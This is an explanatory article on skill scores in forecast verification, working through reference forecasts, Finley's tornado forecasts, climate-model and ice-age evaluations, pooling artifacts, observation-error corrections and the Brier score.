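# Skill scores in forecast verification: what a score of one means, and why a high score can still fall outside the uncertainty

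## What a skill score measures

A skill score measures how much better a forecast did than some simple alternative. A forecast can have a high score and still miss the observations by more than the known uncertainties explain. For example, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found that a 1982 projection of global warming by the oil company Exxon scored 82% for skill but narrowly failed their test of consistency with the temperatures that followed.

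Both results belong to forecast verification, which measures how good forecasts were by comparing them with later observations. Much of it developed in meteorology, where skill scores are still most common. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use them as headline figures, and cites other uses in macroeconomics, medicine and baseball.

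### Errors and how to average them

A forecast, for these purposes, is a stated value for something not yet known, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. The observation is the value that instruments later record, and the error is the forecast minus the observation. A single error says little, since bad forecasters have lucky days, so verification works with averages over many forecasts. Averaging the raw errors will not do, because a forecast five degrees too warm on Monday and five degrees too cold on Tuesday would come out as perfect. The usual measures therefore get rid of the sign first. The mean squared error (MSE) does this by squaring:

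MSE = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − observation)²

Here N is the number of forecasts and the sum runs over all of them. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors.

*Forecast verification*, a guide by the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject (JWGFVR), illustrates these measures with ten days of temperature forecasts. The last row below adds the errors from forecasting 14°C every day, the guide's assumed long-term average for the place.

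| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observation (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error | 6 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Error of a constant 14°C | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −2 | −5 | −9 | −10 |

The squared errors of the real forecasts add up to 100, so the MSE is 10 squared degrees, a unit that is hard to interpret. The RMSE is in ordinary degrees, at 3.16°C. The mean absolute error is a little smaller, at 2.8°C, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses. The large miss on the first day accounts for about a fifth of the total absolute error but more than a third of the total squared error.

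Whether an RMSE of 3.16°C is good depends on how hard the weather was to forecast. It would be very poor on a tropical island where every day is much like the last, but it looks respectable for the ten days in the table, when the temperature climbed from −1°C to 24°C. JWGFVR points out that forecasts can be accurate merely because the weather was easy to forecast. Skill takes this into account by comparing a forecast with a reference forecast, which is a simple forecast, such as "no change" or the long-term average, that anyone could have issued without special knowledge. The constant 14°C is a forecast of this kind. Its MSE over the ten days is 50.8 and its RMSE is 7.13°C.

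### The formula and its scale

A skill score combines the two errors into one number. The general formula, in the form that Wheatcroft gives, is

SS = (A_forecast − A_reference) / (A_perfect − A_reference)

where A is whatever measure of accuracy the verifier has picked. The bottom line is the whole distance from the reference forecast to perfection, and the top line is how much of that distance the forecast covered. Nearly any accuracy measure will serve, according to the glossary of the American Meteorological Society. It makes no difference whether high values of the measure are good (as with the share of correct forecasts) or bad (as with the MSE), since the signs above and below the line flip together.

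When A is an error, a perfect forecast has A_perfect = 0, and the formula shrinks. Writing E for the error:

SS = (E_forecast − E_reference) / (0 − E_reference) = 1 − E_forecast / E_reference

Most of what follows uses this version of the score. For the ten temperature forecasts, with RMSE as the error, it gives 1 − 3.16/7.13 = 0.56. The forecaster's RMSE was 56% lower than the constant forecast's.

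A score of one means that the forecast has no error. A score between zero and one is the fraction of the reference's error that the forecast removed, so 0.5 means it removed half. A score of zero means that the forecast did exactly as well as the reference, and a negative score means that it did worse. In general, the score has no lower limit, because a forecast can be wrong by any amount. The scale is also lopsided. A forecast with half the reference's error scores 0.5, one with twice the error scores −1, and one with ten times the error scores −9.

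Scores far below zero occur in practice. Briggs and Ruppert (2004), in *Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions*, scored two practitioners of alternative medicine who judged which of 36 patients had a disease. Most of the patients did not have it, so the natural reference was to answer "no disease" every time. One practitioner did this and scored zero. The other tried to diagnose the patients and scored −2.75, making nearly four times as many mistakes as the reference.

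### Finley's tornadoes

Why not simply report how often a forecaster was right? Verification had this argument at its very beginning, in 1884, over the tornado forecasts of Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story in detail. From March to May of that year Finley issued forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, each of them saying whether conditions favoured tornadoes over the next several hours. In July Finley published the results, with percentages of correct forecasts that generally exceeded 95. The pooled counts are these:

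| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. But the bottom row shows that tornadoes struck on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed this out within two months and traced the fallacy to the assumption that "tornado" and "no tornado" are equally hard to forecast. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a ruder letter, signed only "G.", that appeared in *Science* that August: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average a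 good 95%.

The skill formula turns the complaint into a number. Take the count of correct forecasts as the measure of accuracy and "never a tornado" as the reference. A perfect forecaster would have been right all 2,803 times, so

SS = (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51 = −0.86

Counting errors gives the same answer. The ignoramus makes 51 mistakes, one for each tornado. Finley's 28 correct warnings remove 28 of those mistakes, but his 72 false alarms add 72 new ones, for a total of 95. His skill score is therefore 1 − 95/51, or −0.86, even though 96.6% of his forecasts were right.

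A hundred tornado forecasts made at random would have correctly predicted about two tornadoes. Finley correctly predicted 28, a rate that Ebert and Milne put at roughly fifteen times chance. With random forecasting as the reference, the same formula gives +0.36, so the score depends heavily on the choice of reference.

The score also depends on how errors are weighted. The score of −0.86 treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, but few people in tornado-prone areas would agree. Briggs and Ruppert give a general version of their score that can weight the two errors differently. Suppose that a missed tornado is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Finley's 23 misses and 72 false alarms then give a total penalty of 230 + 72 = 302, and the ignoramus's 51 misses give 510. With the same forecasts and the same reference, Finley's skill is now 1 − 302/510 = +0.41. Finley beats the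 ignoramus whenever a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

### One forecast, several scores

The error measure matters even when nobody disagrees about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that a forecast has an RMSE of 2 and the reference forecast an RMSE of 4. On RMSE the skill is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. The MSEs of the same two forecasts are 4 and 16, and on MSE the skill is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Since the MSE is just the square of the RMSE, one score converts into the other exactly:

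SS_MSE = 1 − (1 − SS_RMSE)²

The two versions are equal at zero and at one. Between those values the MSE version is higher, and the gap is widest, at a quarter of a point, in the case just given. Below zero the MSE version is lower, so a forecast with twice the reference's RMSE scores −1 on the RMSE version and −3 on the MSE version. If two forecasts of the same outcomes are compared with the same reference, both versions always rank them in the same order, although the better forecast can look more impressive on one version than on the other.

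The ten days of temperatures show how much a skill score depends on the error measure. Against the constant 14°C, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.80 on MSE, 0.56 on RMSE and 0.52 on mean absolute error. All three scores are correct, so a forecaster with something to sell could report only the highest.

Different groups also use different versions of the skill score. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored climate models on RMSE against a projection of no change, and Supran and colleagues did the same for Exxon's projections. Weather services often prefer the squared version, called "reduction of variance". On that scale, Exxon's 82% would be about 97%. The Met Office's *Global NWP Index documentation* (2010) uses the squared version to compare the office's global weather model with a forecast of no change. The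 Met Office then combines its skill scores into an index that it sets to 100 at the level of 31 March 2000, so an index of 100 does not mean a perfect forecast.

Wheatcroft warns against comparing skill scores based on different error measures, even though they all have a maximum of one. Some are also easier to interpret than others. If a forecast has a mean absolute error of 3 and its reference has one of 4, the skill score is 0.25, so the forecasts were, on average, 25% closer to the outcomes. If 3 and 4 are mean squared errors, the score is also 0.25, but a 25% reduction in average squared distance is hard to picture. It corresponds to a reduction of only about 13% in RMSE.

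People often write skill scores as percentages, which makes them easy to mistake for the share of forecasts that were right or for a probability. The ten temperature forecasts score 80% on MSE although none matched the observed value exactly, and Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time but score −86%. A skill score compares two errors after the outcome is known, and it is quite often negative, which a probability cannot be. A skill of 82% therefore does not mean that the projection had an 82% chance of being right, or that the next one from the same model will have that chance.

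A skill score is easy to confuse with the share of projections that were accurate, because a paper can report both as percentages. Supran and colleagues report that 63 to 83% of the projections in Exxon's documents were accurate and that the average skill score was 67 to 75%. The first range is the share of projections that passed the consistency test, which was ten out of 16, or ten out of 12 if each graph or table counts only once. The second is an average of how much error the projections removed. The 1982 projection's skill score of 82% raises that average, but the projection is not one of the ten that passed the test.

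## How the reference forecast sets the zero point

Finley's tornado forecasts scored −0.86 against one reference and +0.36 against another. The choice of reference therefore determines how good a forecast must be to count as skilful.

### The usual references

Most verifiers choose the reference from a short list of simple forecasts. Persistence assumes that the latest observation will continue, for example that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's. Climatology forecasts the long-term average, which can be one figure for the whole year or a separate figure for each month or week. In work on climate change, the usual reference is no change, a form of persistence that assumes the next 30 years will be like the recent past. A continued trend assumes instead that temperatures will keep rising or falling at their recent rate.

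Each field adapts these reference forecasts to its subject. For solar power, persistence usually means forecasting that output at noon tomorrow will equal output at noon today, according to the review *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026). A better version, "smart persistence", assumes that the ratio of actual sunlight to clear-sky sunlight stays the same, and calculates the clear-sky sunlight from the known path of the sun. It is harder to beat than simple persistence, though it requires no special insight into the weather.

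A reference should also be a forecast that somebody could have issued at the time. The observations cannot be the reference, because the skill formula divides by the reference's error and theirs is zero.

### Persistence against climatology

Whether persistence or climatology is the stronger reference depends on how long conditions last. Statisticians measure this by the autocorrelation, ρ, which is the correlation between values a given time apart. It is close to 1 when today's value is a good guide to the later one and 0 when it is no guide at all. Suppose that a quantity varies around a steady mean with variance σ². Climatology always forecasts the mean, so its MSE is σ². Persistence has an MSE of

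MSE_persistence = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Persistence and climatology have equal MSE when ρ, the correlation between the starting value and the outcome, is 0.5. Persistence is better above that value and climatology is better below it. For forecasts far enough ahead, ρ falls to zero and persistence has twice the MSE of climatology, because the starting value and the outcome vary independently about the mean. Its RMSE is then √2, or about 1.4, times as large. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same pattern and sets the sensible standard that a weather model has useful skill only while it beats both references.

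Some forms of climatology are also harder to beat than others. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for machine-learning weather models, compares several references for the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. A single long-term average has an RMSE of 5.51°C, which is worse than persistence three days ahead (4.23°C) or five days ahead (4.56°C). An average for each week of the year, which allows for the seasons, has an RMSE of 3.50°C, and persistence can match it only for the first day or two.

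### Murphy's argument for the strongest naive forecast

Verifiers had long agreed in principle that the reference should be the most accurate naive method available. A weaker reference gives forecasters credit for things that took no skill. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that this principle had made surprisingly little difference to what verifiers did.

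The most accurate naive method is usually neither climatology nor persistence. A weighted average of the two does better than either. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, give it as

combined forecast = ρ × latest observation + (1 − ρ) × long-term mean

The combined forecast stays close to the latest observation when ρ is high and moves towards the mean as ρ falls. Its MSE is σ²(1 − ρ²), which is lower than that of climatology or persistence alone for any ρ between 0 and 1. *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this expression to score solar forecasts. At ρ = 0.5, climatology and persistence have the same MSE, and the combination's is 25% lower. A forecast with an MSE 40% below climatology's would then score 0.40 against either of them but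 only 0.20 against the combination.

The ten days of temperatures from the previous section show the same thing on a small scale. A persistence forecast needs the previous day's temperature, so the comparison covers days 2 to 10. An equally weighted average is enough for the combination.

| Reference | RMSE of the reference (°C) | Skill of the forecasts (RMSE 2.67°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 14°C | 5.61 | 0.52 |
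| Yesterday's temperature | 5.26 | 0.49 |
| Average of the two | 4.27 | 0.38 |

The average does well because the errors of the two forecasts it combines often have opposite signs. On day 2 the constant forecast was 6°C too warm and the previous day's temperature was 9°C too cold, so their average was only 1.5°C too cold.

Murphy expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if verifiers adopted the combination. Solar forecasting gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) collected 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers and used regression to allow for differences such as climate zone and type of model. Scores against plain persistence were higher than scores against the combination by about 16 percentage points for forecasts up to an hour ahead, 52 points for one to six hours and 11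 points for longer forecasts. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the regression compares different forecasts in different papers, but scores against plain persistence were higher, as expected from the algebra.

Nguyen and Müsgens also found that skill rose with lead time, up to nearly six hours. They attribute this to the reference forecasts getting worse faster than the forecasts being scored. A skill score can therefore rise even while the forecast's error grows.

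A model can show no skill when the reference is strong. In *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, Knaff and Landsea (1997) built a reference for forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They combined persistence, the recent trend and climatology to make what they intended as the best possible "no-skill" forecast. Landsea and Knaff (2000) then used it to judge 12 models that had forecast the very strong El Niño of 1997–98 in real time. None of the models had a lower RMSE than the reference at lead times of up to eight months. Some did better on the onset or on the decay, but none did better on both at six to eight months.

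At lead times of 6 to 11 months, neither the reference nor any of the models predicted even half of the event's peak size. The best naive forecast can still be a poor forecast. Low skill doesn't make a forecast useless, however, because a user who would otherwise have no forecast benefits from whatever accuracy it has, including the part that comes from persistence.

Murphy's rule also has a limit, because a verifier who keeps improving the reference will eventually have built another forecasting model. Voyant and colleagues therefore consider only references that need no dedicated knowledge to apply, and choose the most accurate of these. People can disagree about which references are simple enough, and a skill of zero has no meaning until they agree.

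### From a high score to a negative one

The choice of reference can turn an apparently impressive forecast into one that is worse than nothing. Suppose that a forecaster issues a temperature for each season of the coming year, for a place with cold winters and warm summers:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average for the season (°C) | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
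| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 11 | 17 | 7 |
| Observation (°C) | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Every forecast is wrong by 2°C, so the forecaster's RMSE is 2°C. If the reference is the long-term average for the whole year, 10°C, its errors are 7, 1, −9 and 1°C. These give an RMSE of 5.74°C, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 2/5.74 = 0.65. If the reference is instead the average for each season, it is wrong by 1°C every time. Its RMSE is then 1°C, half the forecaster's, and the skill is 1 − 2/1 = −1.

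The score of 0.65 is arithmetically correct, but the forecaster earned it by predicting that summer would be warmer than winter. The choice of reference in *WeatherBench* can inflate a score in the same way, though by less. A five-day temperature forecast with an RMSE of 4°C would score 0.27 against the single long-term average and −0.14 against the weekly average.

### Hansen's 1988 forecast

For global warming, the main dispute is whether the reference forecast should assume no change or a continued trend. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen presented a model's forecast of future warming to the US Congress. Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, scored that forecast against a reference of no change and found that it had skill.

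Hargreaves used a forecast of no change as the reference because, over periods of about 20 years in the historical record, it had done better on average than extrapolating a trend. Earlier trends, such as those of 1880–1910 and 1910–1940, had ended abruptly, so extrapolating them would have given badly wrong forecasts. On the evidence available in 1988, no change was therefore the stronger of the two naive forecasts, and Murphy's rule is to use the stronger one. That evidence was thin, however, because a record of little more than a century contains few separate 20-year periods.

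Critics object that a forecast of no change is too easy to beat, and they point out that modellers have an incentive to choose an easy reference. They would rather extrapolate whatever trends or cycles the previous century shows. The choice of reference can turn a positive score into a negative one. Suppose that a model predicts 0.8°C of warming, a continued trend gives 0.4°C and the outcome is 0.5°C. The model is wrong by 0.3°C and the no-change forecast by 0.5°C, so the model scores 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4 against no change. The trend is wrong by only 0.1°C, so the model scores 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2 against it.

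Defenders of the baseline reply that extrapolation looks like a good reference only in hindsight. In 1988 the main reason to expect the warming to continue was the physics in the models, so a reference that assumes continued warming cannot be a naive alternative to them. They add that skill scores are meant for comparing forecasts on a common scale, not for boasting about a positive score.

This reply seems right for Hansen's forecast. It is much less convincing for a projection issued after several decades of steady warming, when anyone could have extended the trend. A verifier could report both scores, but would still have to decide how many past years to fit the trend to.

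In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan (2014) call the forecast's skill significant but note that too little of the model's output survives for a detailed analysis. They also cite a study in which climate models did clearly worse than simple statistical methods at forecasting the next decade or so. Beating a no-change forecast over a long warming period is therefore weak evidence of skill on shorter time scales.

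### Two references for the last ice age

Modellers can also test climate models on the distant past. *Skill and reliability of climate model ensembles at the Last Glacial Maximum* (Hargreaves, Annan and colleagues, 2013) tested 11 models on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when large ice sheets covered northern lands and the air held much less carbon dioxide. It compared the models' cooling, relative to the recent climate, with estimates for 300 places at sea and 95 on land, which other researchers had reconstructed from pollen, ice cores and similar evidence. The scores used RMSE, with a correction for errors in the reconstructions.

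The first reference was no change: the ice age was no colder than the present. Against it the models generally had positive skill on land, at sea and on both together. Hargreaves and colleagues call this "a rather minimal baseline", because a model can beat it with any response between 0 and 2 times the true size. To see why, suppose that the true change at some place is c and that the model predicts k times as much. The model's error has size |k − 1| × |c|. The error of no change is |c|. Dividing one by the other gives

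SS = 1 − |k − 1|

The skill is positive whenever k lies between 0 and 2, so it falls below zero only if the model gets the direction of the change wrong or more than doubles its size. A model scores 0.1 if its cooling is 1.9 times the correct size or only a tenth of it. A skill of 0.5 corresponds to a response that is half or 1.5 times the correct size. With many places, the same limits apply on average, so a model can be far outside them in some regions and still score above zero overall.

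Exxon's score of 82% is also relative to a forecast of no change. It means that the projection's typical error was about 18% of the change that occurred, which is much better than the minimum. The projection may not have beaten every simple forecast of warming by that margin.

The second reference was much harder to beat. It assumed the same cooling everywhere, equal to the average of the reconstructed values, so nobody could have issued it in advance. Hargreaves and colleagues compare it to a perfectly tuned model of the simplest kind, which gets the overall cooling right but contains no information about where the cooling was strongest. A model can beat this reference only by getting the geographical pattern at least partly right.

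No model had high skill against this reference, and more than half had negative skill when land and ocean were assessed separately. The average of all the models had positive skill on land and higher skill than any individual model over the ocean. The simulations were the same in both tests. They predicted a cooling of roughly the right size, but most of them were worse than a uniform cooling at predicting the differences from place to place within the land or within the ocean.

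The scores improved greatly when land and ocean were scored together. In the reconstructions, the land points cooled by 6.53°C on average and the ocean points by only 1.98°C. The models reproduced much of this contrast, which a uniform cooling lacks. The contrast accounts for nearly a third of the variance in the data, so a model could raise its score a lot by reproducing it, without getting the details of either region right.

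The study also covered the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the annual average forcing was close to its pre-industrial value. Most models had negative skill on most of the data, and none scored above 0.1. One reason may be that a forecast of no change does well when little changed overall. Hargreaves and colleagues also suspect that the models lack some feedbacks and that the land data represent only their immediate surroundings.

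### Skill from mixing different climates

The models' better score on land and ocean together was legitimate, because the contrast between the two was part of what they had to predict. Combining places is more of a problem when their differences are already known. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show that combining such places can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful.

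They imagine a planet with two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The best anyone can do is to state the long-term odds for each island. Suppose that the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and on 10% of days on the cold one, and that a forecaster announces these two probabilities every day. One can score such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the MSE of a probability when an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. In ten typical days on the warm island, the forecast is off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once:

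(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09

The Brier score for the cold island is also 0.09. If we pool the days from both islands, the event happens on half of them, so the pooled climatology is a forecast of 50% every day, which has a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25. Measured against that forecast, the forecaster's skill appears to be 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Measured against each island's own climatology, it is 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0, which is correct because the forecaster cannot tell on which days the event is more likely on a given island.

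The false skill grows as the climates move apart:

| Chance of the event on the two islands | Brier score of the forecasts | Brier score of the pooled reference | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Hamill and Juras found the same rise in this score and two other common ones in a simulation of 40,000 days. They also point out that once false skill has pushed every forecast's score close to one, good and mediocre forecasts score almost the same, so a verifier can no longer tell which model is better. Pooling seasons inflates the score in the same way as pooling islands, which is why the forecaster in the four-season example scored 0.65.

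Pooling can also give some places far more weight than others. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts worthless for one island and good for the other. They used the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all occasions when the event occurred or was forecast, adjusted for lucky hits. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the separate scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. They then made temperatures on the second island more variable, so that the event became common there. That island's score rose to 0.53, and the pooled score rose almost as high, to 0.50, because the second island now supplied more than 98% of the hits.

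Hamill and Juras found the same effect in real forecasts. They scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the contiguous United States on whether more than 5 mm would fall in a day. Pooling the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415, although most individual places scored much lower. When they sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28, so pooling had accounted for nearly a third of the original score.

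Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to score each climate separately, but this needs enough data in every group. Another is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a day warmer than the local median. A third approach is to use a local reference. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of tropical Africa, cites Hamill and Juras's warning and uses past observations from the same place, within two days of the same calendar date, as its reference. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras recommend running the climatological forecast through the whole calculation, to check that it scores zero, before scoring any real forecast.

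## What a score of one means, and when it can be reached

A skill score of zero means that a forecast did as well as the reference forecast, and a score of one means that the forecast's measured error was zero. Even the best possible forecast usually scores less than one, because the observations contain errors and part of the outcome is unpredictable.

### Zero error on one set of data

A score of one means the forecast matched every observation exactly, for the quantity, period and data the verifier chose. Changing any of these could give a much lower score.

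Suppose a forecaster predicts a low of 5°C and a high of 25°C for a day that ranges from 10°C to 20°C. The midpoint of 15°C is exactly right, so the forecast has a skill of one on the midpoint, although the low and the high are each wrong by 5°C. Similarly, a climate model could match the global average temperature with too much warming over land and too little over the ocean.

A score of one also doesn't show that the method behind the forecast is right. The observations in the earlier four-season example were 3, 9, 19 and 9°C. A cubic curve can pass exactly through any four points, so a curve fitted to these temperatures afterwards would have a skill of one, but it would give −45°C for the following winter. Climate models are much more constrained than a cubic curve, but modellers adjust them to match past data. Hargreaves and colleagues tested models on the last ice age partly because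 modellers had not used that period directly in developing them. Even so, they caution that the models with the most realistic past climates may not give the most accurate predictions.

The choice of data can matter as much as the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard records of land temperatures in 2022, both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with one fixed version of a weather model. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of the centre's high-resolution forecasts. The study defined record heat as a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 had 622,799 such cases in 2022 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

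Imagine a forecaster who predicted every record in HRES-fc0 and no others. Against HRES-fc0, the skill is one. Against ERA5, the same forecasts contain 478,550 false alarms and 305,531 misses, or 784,081 mistakes. Somebody who never forecast a record would make only 622,799. With that as the reference, as for Finley's tornadoes, the skill is

1 − 784,081/622,799 = −0.26

The comparison is a little harsh, since many of the mismatched records came from similar days and nearby places. But a forecast can clearly be perfect on one credible dataset and worse than useless on another.

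Average errors also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI weather models over South Asia, compared forecasts with ERA5 and with observations from 458 Indian weather stations. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the errors were about twice as large against the stations as against ERA5. All the models were trained on ERA5, so it is not surprising that they matched it better.

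### Errors in the observations

Verifiers usually treat the observations as the truth. JWGFVR considers this tolerable if the observational errors are much smaller than the forecast errors, but this is no longer always the case for short-range forecasts. *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty* (Mittermaier and Stephenson, 2015) reports that at least a quarter of the Met Office's six-hour temperature forecasts for individual sites came within 0.2°C of the observation. The instrument's typical error is about 0.1°C.

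Timing adds to the error because British stations usually record the temperature ten minutes before the hour, while the forecast is for the hour itself. Mittermaier and Stephenson used minute-by-minute readings to calculate how much error this mismatch would give a perfect forecaster. At Heathrow in June 2013, the mean absolute error would have been 0.22°C. Some of that came from regular daily warming and cooling, which a forecaster could correct for, but about 0.13°C came from rapid fluctuations that nobody could have forecast. The mismatch is not negligible compared with the errors in the Met Office's forecasts for Heathrow in 2014, which averaged 0.6 to 0.8°C in absolute terms after statistical correction.

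To see what such errors do to a skill score, suppose that they are unrelated to the errors of the forecast. On average, the two then add up in squared form:

measured MSE = true MSE + e²

Here e is the RMS observational error. A perfect forecast has a true MSE of zero but a measured MSE of e², so it scores less than one.

Hargreaves and colleagues needed to deal with this because reconstructions of ancient temperatures have large errors. They start from the ordinary skill score based on RMSE:

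S = 1 − √[ Σ(mᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ(nᵢ − oᵢ)² ]

For each place i, mᵢ is the model's value, oᵢ is the value in the data and nᵢ is the reference forecast. They then subtract the expected contribution of the data errors from both sums:

S = 1 − √[ (Σ(mᵢ − oᵢ)² − Σeᵢ²) / (Σ(nᵢ − oᵢ)² − Σeᵢ²) ]

where eᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in each data value.

For example, suppose the true temperature changes have an RMS size of 3°C, the data errors have an RMS size of 1°C, and the reference is no change. The reference then has a measured MSE of 3² + 1² = 10, and a perfect model has a measured MSE of 1. Without the correction, the perfect model scores 1 − √(1/10) = 0.68. With the correction, it scores 1 − √[(1 − 1)/(10 − 1)] = 1.

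The uncorrected ceiling depends on how large the true change is compared with the data errors, and on whether the score uses RMSE or MSE:

| True change ÷ data error | Highest expected skill on RMSE | Highest expected skill on MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Data errors lower the RMSE version much more. Even when they are a tenth as large as the change, a perfect model scores only 0.90.

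The stated data errors averaged 1.73°C, and the reconstructed temperature changes had a standard deviation of 3.5°C. Without the correction, a perfect ice-age model's expected score would have been at most about 1 − 1.73/3.5 = 0.51 against uniform cooling, the harder reference.

The correction also changes the scores of imperfect models. In the 3°C example, a model with a true RMSE of 1.5°C has a corrected skill of 0.50 but an uncorrected skill of 0.43. One with a true RMSE of 6°C has a corrected skill of −1 and an uncorrected skill of −0.92. Data errors add the same amount to the MSE of the forecast and of the reference, which pulls every score towards zero.

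### When the corrected score is undefined

The corrected formula sometimes has no real answer. If the data errors are 1°C, as before, but the model's measured RMSE is only 0.8°C, the sum in the numerator is negative (0.64 − 1 = −0.36 per data point), and a negative number has no real square root. The same problem occurs if the reference forecast fits the data so closely that the sum in the denominator is negative. If both sums are negative, the minus signs cancel and the formula gives a meaningless number that looks normal, so a verifier should check each sum separately.

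Hargreaves and colleagues treat an undefined score as a warning. No model should match the data more closely than the data errors allow, since "even reality only just achieves this close a match". When the score is undefined, either the data errors are smaller than stated, or modellers have tuned the model so closely to the data that it reproduces some of the errors as well as the truth. Such tuning violates the correction's assumption that the model's errors are independent of the data errors.

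Luck is another possible explanation. A perfect model's measured errors are the data errors, and the sum of their squares will fall below its expected value about half the time, leaving the corrected score undefined. The size of the shortfall therefore matters. In the example, the measured MSE is 36% lower than the data errors imply. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, a perfect model would produce a shortfall at least that large about one time in five with ten data points, but only about one time in 500 with a hundred.

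The correction also depends on good estimates of the data errors. If the errors are overstated, a model with positive skill gets too high a score. The score of the model with a true RMSE of 1.5°C would rise from 0.50 to 0.64 if the verifier put the data errors at 1.5°C when they were 1°C. The error estimates in the ice-age study could be wrong, because the compilers of the ocean data gave only the relative reliability of each value, which Hargreaves and colleagues chose to read as degrees. For the mid-Holocene, some stated errors were as small as 0.04°C. Replacing them all with 2°C barely changed the results, which were poor either way.

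### Outcomes that nobody can predict exactly

Even with perfect observations of the outcome, a score of one is usually unattainable. Wheatcroft uses weather models to explain why. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the measured starting state grow, so even a flawless model would give a range of possible outcomes, and the best possible forecast is a set of probabilities.

The Brier score, which came up earlier in the example of the two islands, is the MSE of such forecasts:

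BS = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier score ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The Brier skill score is the usual skill score with the Brier score as the error.

Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.8 on half the days and 0.2 on the rest. An ideal forecaster knows which days are which and states these probabilities. On the days with a 0.8 chance, the expected Brier score is

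0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

and by symmetry it is also 0.16 on the other days. Climatology says 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. The ideal forecaster's skill is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Nobody with the same information can expect to do better.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated on the two kinds of day | Expected Brier score | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
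| Cautious | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Ideal | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Always certain | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

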